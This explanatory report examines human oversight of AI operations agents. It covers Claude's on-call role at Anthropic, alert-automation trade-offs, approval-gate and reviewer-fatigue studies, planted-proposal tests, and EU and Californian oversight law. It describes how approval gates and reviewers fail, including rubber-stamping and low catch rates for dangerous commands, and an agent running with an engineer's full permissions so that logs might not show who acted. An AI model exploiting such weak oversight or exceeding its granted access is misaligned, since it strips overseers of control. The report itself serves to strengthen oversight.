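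### Anthropic's engineers on Claude

Anthropic makes the Claude models and also uses them to keep its own services running. In the March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie said that Claude did not handle on-call work for the service that runs it, although Palcuie often consulted Claude before looking at a dashboard.

Palcuie finds Claude better than any person at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, it traced a burst of errors to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have recorded a software bug and not called in the account abuse team.

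Claude does worse at telling a cause from a coincidence. The service keeps a cache of work it has already done on users' prompts. When the cache fails, servers repeat that work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude kept concluding that traffic had grown and that the service needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written instruction fixes this case, but Palcuie expects similar mistakes in others. An agent with L3 authority would have kept adding servers while the cache stayed broken. Newer models may make the mistake less often, and a team can check this by replaying its own past incidents.

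Palcuie also uses numbered levels, adapted from those for driverless cars, but they don't match Google's. At Palcuie's level 3, where Anthropic's reliability team now is, people and AI both take part in the response. People stop taking part only at level 4, whereas software at Google's L3 can already approve and carry out some repairs alone. Two companies that both report "level 3" may therefore give their agents very different authority.

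Another Anthropic team gives Claude a larger role. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude responds first to failures in the systems that build and test the company's code, posting its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Faults in these systems delay Anthropic's own engineers, while faults in the Claude service affect customers directly, so the difference between the two teams is consistent with the cost rule.

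Most of Claude's fixes are code changes that the on-call engineer reviews and releases. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting someone had switched on that morning. Claude judged that the change was safe to reverse, and an engineer's colleague reversed it. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

Claude also decides whether an alert justifies paging someone or can wait until morning. A typical rule is to page if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. This decision carries authority even though it changes nothing in the live system, because wrongly waiting can let a fault run all night. Anthropic doesn't report how often that happens.

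A separate agent gradually turns new features on or off and watches for problems. It runs with the permissions of the engineer who built it, which Google's rules forbid. If it malfunctioned, it could do anything the engineer could do, and the logs might not show which of them had acted.

Both accounts come from the company that makes Claude, though Palcuie's is unusually critical of it. Anthropic's 14 minutes and Kiro's 13 minutes and 35 seconds are both times to a diagnosis and don't include the repair. An engineer who answers a page in five minutes would already be working on the problem by then.

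### Reviewing every alert or acting at once

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared full human review with automatic action in a simulation of security alerts. A language model had judged alerts from a run with 73 simulated attacks. Canale then applied three policies:

- A person reviews every alert.
- The software isolates the account or machine at once if the model calls the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closes the alert if the model calls it benign, and sends the rest to a person.
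- The third policy is the same as the second, but isolation requires 95% confidence.

| | Every alert reviewed | Automatic at 80% | Automatic at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 | Not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not reported |
| Automatic actions a day | – | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions a day | – | 2 | 1.3 |

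Automatic action was about three times as fast and removed over 90% of the reviews, but it contained about half as many attacks. One in eight automatic actions hit harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. The stricter automatic policy reduced that to about one in eleven. The run covered only two days, so the difference between the two automatic policies is one or two wrongful actions.

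The two median times cover different sets of attacks, since each includes only the attacks that its policy contained. The 17 may have been the easier ones, in which case reviewers might have dealt with them quickly too. But Canale drew the reviewers' delays from a distribution based on working hours. If those delays didn't grow with the number of alerts waiting, 28.7 minutes is too short for a team with 76 reviews a day.

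Full review required 70 more reviews a day and contained 15 more attacks over the run, which is fewer than ten extra reviews for each extra attack contained. That would be a good trade for most security teams, but a poor one against attacks that do most of their damage in the first ten minutes.

Canale attributes part of the loss to attacks that the model closed as benign. Closing an alert is a decision to do nothing, and here it needed no approval and had no follow-up check. None of the three policies combined automatic isolation with human review of every benign verdict. Such a policy could keep most of the speed and catch some of the missed attacks, but it would require more reviews.

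Canale built both the simulator and the detection system, so this too is a developer's test of their own system, although the code and results are public. It is the only one of these accounts that reports both a team's gains and its losses, for the same cases, when software acts without approval. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius.

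## How people handle what is escalated

An approval step protects a service only if the approver can recognise a bad proposal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time.

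Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 89% of them. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed.

The cost rule already allows for an engineer who is sometimes wrong, but a catch rate this low would reverse the decision at the payment service. Suppose the system asks for approval at 3 a.m., when a page costs the usual 10, and the engineer rejects only 13.6% of the restarts that would fail. The expected cost is then 20.4, compared with 12 for restarting without asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the engineer catches more than 83% of the bad restarts. During the day, when a request might cost only 2, catching 17% would be enough. Both figures assume that the engineer never rejects a good restart and can fix every fault they catch.

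On-call engineers may do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic was about to make the automatic check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and many repairs that an operations system escalates are such changes.

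### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suggests that many approve by reflex, but careful reviewers could produce the same figure. The table compares a perfect reviewer with one who rejects 3% of requests at random, when 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are wrong.

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
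| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong requests caught | 30 | about 1 |
| Good requests rejected | 0 | about 29 |

The approval rate doesn't show how well people review requests unless we also know how many of the requests were wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes the same point about records that contain only an accept or reject decision.

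Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they don't approve everything automatically. This doesn't prove that they neglect the smaller requests, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command, and the plans may have been wrong more often.

Always approving an agent's actions is also weak evidence that people trust it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Microsoft's advice to let an agent act alone on the patterns a team always approves could therefore lead a tired team to give an agent more authority without ever having checked its work.

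### Whether reviewers become less careful

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in total. Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they hadn't just become more lenient overall.

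Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely reason that reviewers approved more and commented less. They reason that reviewers whose trust in the agents was justified would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. However, comments show how many problems reviewers reported, not how closely they looked. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. The agents' developers did release updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

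Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

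Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long developers had used agents. The habits were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

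### Alarm fatigue

Engineers have to notice a request before they can judge it, and people tend to respond late, or not at all, after too many alarms that needed no action. This is called alarm fatigue. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms a day for each intensive-care patient, or one every 105 seconds, and studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

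Operations staff report similar problems. NeuBird AI's *New Study Finds Alert Fatigue Has Become a Production Reliability Risk* (2026) surveyed 1,039 of them, and 44% of organisations reported an outage in the past year caused by ignored or suppressed alerts. Carrier Management (2026) adds that 77% of on-call teams received at least ten alerts a day, and 57% said that fewer than 30% of their alerts needed action. In a Splunk survey covered in ITPro's *IT teams are battling a surge in outages over missed critical alerts*, 13% of respondents worldwide admitted to deliberately ignoring or suppressing alerts. NeuBird and Splunk both sell products for handling alerts, and the respondents judged the causes of their own outages.

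Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events raises about ten false alarms for every real one. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring analysts' resulting fatigue by the share of alerts nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts analysts call malicious, and the fall in their accuracy during a shift. The evidence it cites that accuracy falls is analysts' own impressions.

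In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this fall may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later figure may include more of the careless testers.

If fatigue does reduce accuracy, every unnecessary page makes later pages less useful. The queueing models of Saketos and colleagues and of Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, so they leave out this effect. A system that follows their rules would therefore escalate somewhat too often, even if it estimated every delay correctly.

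### Interruptions and the time needed to understand

A page also disrupts whatever the engineer was doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues, in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when interrupted during work on architecture or security. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, summarises research that found people finish interrupted work faster but with more stress and effort. *Counting the Wait* (2026) notes that interruptions are less disruptive at a natural break between tasks. A system could therefore hold a routine approval request until the engineer reaches such a break, but it can't do this with an urgent page.

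After answering the page, the engineer has to understand the incident, which takes longer. Similarly, the driver of a partly automated car can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies in which drivers took over from the software, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Such figures can easily be mistaken for the time drivers need to understand the traffic.

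*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing AI agents in banks, therefore separates the time to acknowledge a handover from the time to competent control. Google's five-minute response time for urgent pages corresponds to the first. If the payment service's engineer needed another eight minutes to understand the fault, the loss from a page would rise from 10 to 18. The escalation threshold would then fall from 0.833 to 0.70, and the system should restart the service instead of paging. A team can estimate the second time from its incident records by measuring how long passed between the acknowledgement and the first action that helped.

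### Wrong advice from software

A diagnosis attached to the page can save the engineer time, but a wrong one can mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

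| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulated study that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

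People also reject correct AI advice. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public both did this more often than they followed wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and engineers are in a similar position when an operations agent has earned its authority through a long run of successes.

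Wrong advice is hardest to detect when nothing visibly fails, as when a restart hides a memory leak. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily recognised faults that made the automatic checks fail. They often missed faults when the checks passed, and were highly confident that the code was right. Many had run only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

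### What a useful escalation contains

A request for approval should give the engineer enough information to disagree with it. For the payment service, it could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Approve or reject one restart of the payment service. It will interrupt payments in progress for about 20 seconds. |
| Evidence | Memory use has risen since the 2:10 release (graph attached, last reading 3:04). Nobody has checked the database. |
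| Options already rejected | Rolling back the release, because it would also remove a security fix. Waiting, because memory is still rising. |
| Deadline | 3:12, when memory is likely to run out. |
| If nobody answers | The system pages the second engineer. |

The first row describes what the restart will do instead of showing the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without its effects, so the user couldn't make an informed decision. For example, a command that runs an installation script looks routine whatever the script contains.

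The request should also specify what a refusal covers. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. If the payment service's engineer rejects the restart because payments must not stop, the refusal should also cover rebooting the whole machine, since that would stop payments too.

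Evidence is useful if the engineer can check it. A persuasive explanation may not help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Timestamped readings and a list of what the system hasn't checked give the engineer a place to start looking for a different cause.

Listing the rejected options saves the engineer from repeating work and lets them correct the system's reasoning. The rollback in the table is an example. Google Cloud warns that when AI speeds up development, many changes may follow a faulty one, so rolling back can remove important fixes. But an engineer may know that the security fix can wait until morning, which would make the rollback the better choice.

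A handover needs the same parts, except that the decision is still open and the engineer also needs to know what the system has already changed. A full record of the investigation, like the one Google's AI Operator posts, is valuable, but few people will read it all at 3 a.m. *Souffleur* describes the same problem with voice conversations, where a full transcript helps only people who read all of it and the last few lines contain too little. A short summary with the full record available avoids both problems.

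The deadline should be the latest time at which an answer can still make a difference, and it has to give the engineer time to wake up and read the request. With the evidence from 3:04 and a deadline of 3:12, an engineer who takes five minutes to respond has at most three minutes to decide. If that is too short for a real judgement, the system should have asked sooner or chosen without asking.

### Tests of human review

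Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should have to show that its reviewers examine an agent's proposals before approving them. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a record of what an agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits. One of its levels requires a person to approve every material action. If the approval logs show that people accept proposals by reflex, the agent loses that classification and counts as one that acts alone and asks for help when it needs it, regardless of its settings.

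The evidence includes several measurements:

- **Approval latency:** how long a person takes to decide.
- **Edit and rejection rates:** how often people change a proposal or turn it down.
- **Review quality:** how good the decisions were in a sample of cases that someone checks again.
- **Display:** whether the request showed what the action would affect and what the consequences would be.

Latency and rejection rate can each mislead when used alone. A very short latency suggests that nobody read the request, but a long one may only mean that the request waited in a queue. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell. A team should therefore measure latency from when the reviewer opens the request. Rejection rates, like approval rates, depend on how many of the proposals are good. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when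 one reviewer approves many proposals in a row, but if 97% of proposals are good, a perfect reviewer has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row. A long run is a reason to recheck some of the cases, but it doesn't show carelessness by itself.

Planted proposals give more direct evidence. The system occasionally shows the reviewer a proposal that the team knows is wrong, records the answer, and blocks the action. The team can then calculate the catch rate, which it can't do from ordinary logs. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, with one planted command per person.

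A small team would struggle to collect enough answers. If an engineer catches 8 out of 10 planted proposals, the true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%, too wide a range to tell whether 3 a.m. approval requests are worthwhile. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 83%, the team would need 17 catches in a row. If it planted one proposal for every 20 real ones and had three alerts a week, that would take more than two years. Larger teams could pool their results, but an average may hide one reviewer who misses nearly everything.

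The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones. A reviewer only has to be paying attention to reject a command to delete a database, but has to understand the service to reject a proposal to add servers when the real cause is a failed cache. Claude kept making the second mistake at Anthropic. A test at 2 p.m. is weak evidence of how people decide at 3 a.m., but waking someone for a test is as disruptive as a real page. A team could instead add a planted request after a real alert has already woken the engineer, once the service is stable.

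For handovers, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asked for help at the right time, what information it passed on, whether it preserved the state of the work, and what it did during the delay, as well as the two response times. These are proposals in a working draft, with no results yet. They acknowledge that nobody has established which patterns in the logs indicate careful review, or whether catching planted mistakes predicts how people will handle unusual cases. They also want protections for staff, because a manager could use the same records to punish them.

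### The dispute over skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over routine work and leaves people responsible for abnormal situations, so they face harder problems with less practice. She concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, including regular hands-on control and simulation.

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that on-call engineers learn how a service behaves by handling its routine incidents, which AI agents are now taking over. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take much longer to fix, and recommends that engineers regularly practice on simulated outages, as airline pilots rehearse engine failures. Kalache works at Rootly, which helps run such simulations.

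The evidence for this view comes mostly from other fields. Kalache's main example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which crashed 117 seconds after the first warning because the crew misidentified a problem with one engine. The accident shows that a rare failure can overwhelm professionals, but it doesn't show that automation had weakened their skills. In an interview before Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one person said that generating all their code with AI had made their skills "rusty". Neither example measures how well on-call engineers perform before and after they start using agents.

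Google Cloud disagrees, calling it "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth in work. It says engineers should instead design limits for agents and collect the verified examples used to test them. It also expects line-by-line review of far more AI-written code changes to lead to fatigue and rubber-stamping, so it wants people to review designs and policies instead. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans also fits the idea that people engage more with larger decisions.

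Google's diagnostic tools shortened incidents, but that doesn't show whether the engineers who used them could still manage incidents without them. Google's design depends on those skills, because engineers still take over the cases AI Operator doesn't solve and verify its test records. An engineer who no longer knew the service well would be worse at both jobs.

Writing good policies may be no easier than reviewing individual actions. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people can often judge a specific behaviour more easily than they can state the general rule behind it. In their example, someone does not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one. Engineers who stop looking at individual repairs may therefore lose a source of ideas for the rules they are supposed to write.

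Repair times alone can't show whether engineers lose skill when an agent takes over some of their incidents. Suppose a team has 90 easy incidents that take 20 minutes each and 10 hard ones that take 120, an average of 30 minutes. If an agent takes over all the easy ones, the engineers' average rises to 120 minutes, even though nobody has become less skilled. In a fair test, engineers would handle the same kind of simulated incident without AI help, before the agent is introduced and every few months afterwards, and their results would be compared with those of a similar team that has no agent.

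In the meantime, a team can keep its engineers in practice by giving them some real incidents that the agent could handle. At the payment service, a page costs 10 units and a restart that is 95% likely to work has an expected cost of 3, so giving that case to an engineer costs 7 units more. If the restart is only 85% likely to work, the extra cost is 1 unit. Incidents in which the restart's chance of working is just above the escalation threshold therefore add the least cost, and they are also likely to teach an engineer more than a fault that a restart almost always fixes.

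## Legal duties of human oversight

Under the cost rule, a team may let software restart a service without asking anyone whenever asking would cost more than not asking. A legal duty of human oversight can limit that choice. The main example is the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places duties on the makers and users of AI systems according to the risk each system poses. It requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which probably excludes most software that restarts servers.

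### Which operations systems the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The entry closest to IT operations covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system must meet two conditions to fall within it:

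- It directly protects the infrastructure from events that would physically injure people or damage property.
- Its operator is an organisation that an EU country has formally identified as critical. Candidates include cloud providers, data centres, domain-name services and public communications networks.

| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
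| Trouble-ticket management | No |
| Network optimisation or load prediction | No |
| Tools used only for cybersecurity | No |

A bad restart at the payment service loses payments but injures nobody, so its agent falls outside the entry. Most rollbacks and traffic moves also fall outside it, even at a critical cloud provider. An agent that shuts down servers when the cooling fails comes much closer to being covered, because a mistake could damage equipment or start a fire. The Commission would also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. Splitting the job among several agents wouldn't avoid the rules, because under the draft linked agents count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

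Adding an approval gate doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class either. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. At most, it can help show that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task.

The draft is hard to apply to software that advises people. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which lists the draft's examples, classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about functions such as shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. The page also excludes a system that warns of outages, partly because the system "does not act on itself". An agent could therefore become high-risk when its owner lets it act alone, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that human involvement is irrelevant.

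It is also unclear whether the entry covers a rollback agent that could harm people indirectly, for example by taking down a cloud service that a hospital depends on. The draft's focus on direct protection suggests that the agent is still outside the entry, but one stated aim of the entry is to prevent large disruptions to society. No court has settled the point. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that they are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

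### When the duties begin

The oversight duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include both oversight articles discussed below.

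One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) add in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidance covers only classification, and that guidance on compliance will follow. Operators therefore have little official detail on how to comply with the law.

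### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 governs how the provider, meaning the company that develops a high-risk system, designs it. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July amendments. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

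- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state

Google's "Red Button" is a control of the last kind. Cutting an operations agent's power is not enough to halt it in a safe state, because an agent halfway through moving traffic may need to finish or undo that step first.

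Article 14 requires people to approve an action beforehand in only one case, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This suggests that in other cases an agent may act first and report afterwards, if people can still watch, override and stop it. The argument is weaker for actions nobody can undo. If an agent can wipe a disk in a second, overriding it afterwards is useless, and approval beforehand may be the only effective oversight.

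It is also unsettled how quickly the overseer must be able to respond. An engineer who answers a page in five minutes can oversee a slow automated repair but not one that finishes in ten seconds.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service has the duties of both provider and deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

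Deployers may decide how to organise their staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. If the instructions require approval for every shutdown, a deployer must still obtain it, even when short of engineers.

### Decisions about individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. All three require safeguards, which for contract and consent must include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

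The Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would lose protection, because the lender usually could not explain how the agency had reached the score.

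Restarting a server usually falls outside Article 22 because it is a decision about a machine, even if it delays someone's payment. Closing an account, however, is a decision about the account's holder. Claude traced errors at Anthropic to about 4,000 apparently fraudulent accounts, and a system that closed them all automatically would have made about 4,000 such decisions. Whether losing an account is significant enough for Article 22 to apply depends on what the person used it for.

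SCHUFA also matters for approval gates, because a court could find that the system's recommendation was the real decision if an engineer approves nearly every closure it recommends. The judgment sets no minimum amount of human thought, so it is unclear how low an approval rate or how long a reading time would be enough.

Annex III also covers AI systems that allocate work according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. This might include a gate that sends fewer requests to engineers who miss planted mistakes, though it is unlikely to include one that only counts open incidents. The first gate could then be high-risk even though restarting servers is not. No court or regulator has settled this either. If such a gate is high-risk, Article 26 requires the employer to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

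### California's thirty-second rule

California has a more specific duty for driverless vehicles. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 28 April 2026 require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Officials can also send an electronic message directing a company's cars to leave or avoid an area.

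During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, before these rules existed, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. A wait like that would clearly violate the rules.

California has moved away from requiring constant supervision. The California DMV (2018) defined a driverless test vehicle as one that needed a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. A January 2026 draft, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), drops that wording and describes a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information or advice, but doesn't drive it, in a situation the car can't manage. The adopted text, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires companies that remotely support vehicles in public service to follow the state's rules on the qualifications and training of remote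 staff.

The 30-second limit covers calls from officials, not requests for help from the cars, but a surge in those requests can delay answers to officials, as it did during the power cut. Having the cars send fewer requests during a surge could therefore help a company meet its legal duty to be reachable.

### Whether a gate may escalate less when staff are busy

Suppose an agent that shuts down overheating servers counts as high-risk, and its approval gate takes into account how busy the on-call staff are. In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, such a gate escalated less than 3% of cases to a person when load was high.

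One can argue that this weakens the oversight that the law requires. Article 14 ties oversight to risk, and a shutdown does not become safer when engineers are busy. It may be more dangerous during a large outage, so the gate would remove human oversight when it is most needed. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support. On this view, a company with too few engineers must find more or let the agent do less.

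The law can be read as requiring *effective* oversight, which an overwhelmed person can't provide. Suppose 30 requests arrive in an hour and three are wrong. An engineer rushing through all 30 might catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, the rate in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, so about 2.6 wrong actions would go ahead. If the gate sends only the ten riskiest requests, including two of the wrong ones, and the engineer has time to catch 80% of those, about 1.4 would go ahead, including the one the engineer never saw. Article 14's reference to automation bias supports this reading, and "context of use" could include how busy the staff are.

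The reply depends on the gate choosing the right actions to escalate and on the engineer doing better with fewer requests, and an operator would have to demonstrate both. It also doesn't justify running the other 20 actions. The agent could hold any that can safely wait and run only those that are easy to reverse. A gate that always sends the most dangerous actions to a person, and reduces escalation only for minor ones, is much easier to defend than one that escalates almost nothing under load. The argument also fails if staff are overloaded most days, since the gate is then making up for a permanent staff shortage.

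No court or regulator has decided whether workload can justify less oversight. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

### Records that would support such a gate

A log showing that someone clicked "approve" is weak evidence of oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a website hosted by the European Commission, asks whether an organisation could show six months later what the reviewer saw, what confidence score and context they had, which model version was running and whether the reviewer could have intervened.

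A load-sensitive gate needs further records, because the operator also has to defend the cases that no person saw:

- the staff's workload at the time, and how the system measured it
- the threshold the gate used, and the one it would have used on a quiet day
- the action's risk scores, and whether anyone could still have stopped or reversed it
- the result, including a later check that the repair held
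- who was on duty, their training and how quickly they responded
- who approved the gate's settings, and when the team last tested the stop control

The two thresholds let the operator identify actions that ran only because people were busy. One example is restarting the payment service, which has an estimated 0.8 chance of working, while the engineer is handling another incident. If such restarts fail much more often than one time in five, the system's estimates are wrong during busy periods and the gate is hard to defend.

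The legal minimum of six months may be too short for this comparison. A service with three alerts a week has about 78 in that time. If a fifth of them arrive when staff are busy, the operator has about 16 cases to examine, too few to tell a 20% failure rate from a 35% one. Such an operator should keep the records longer, as far as data protection law allows.
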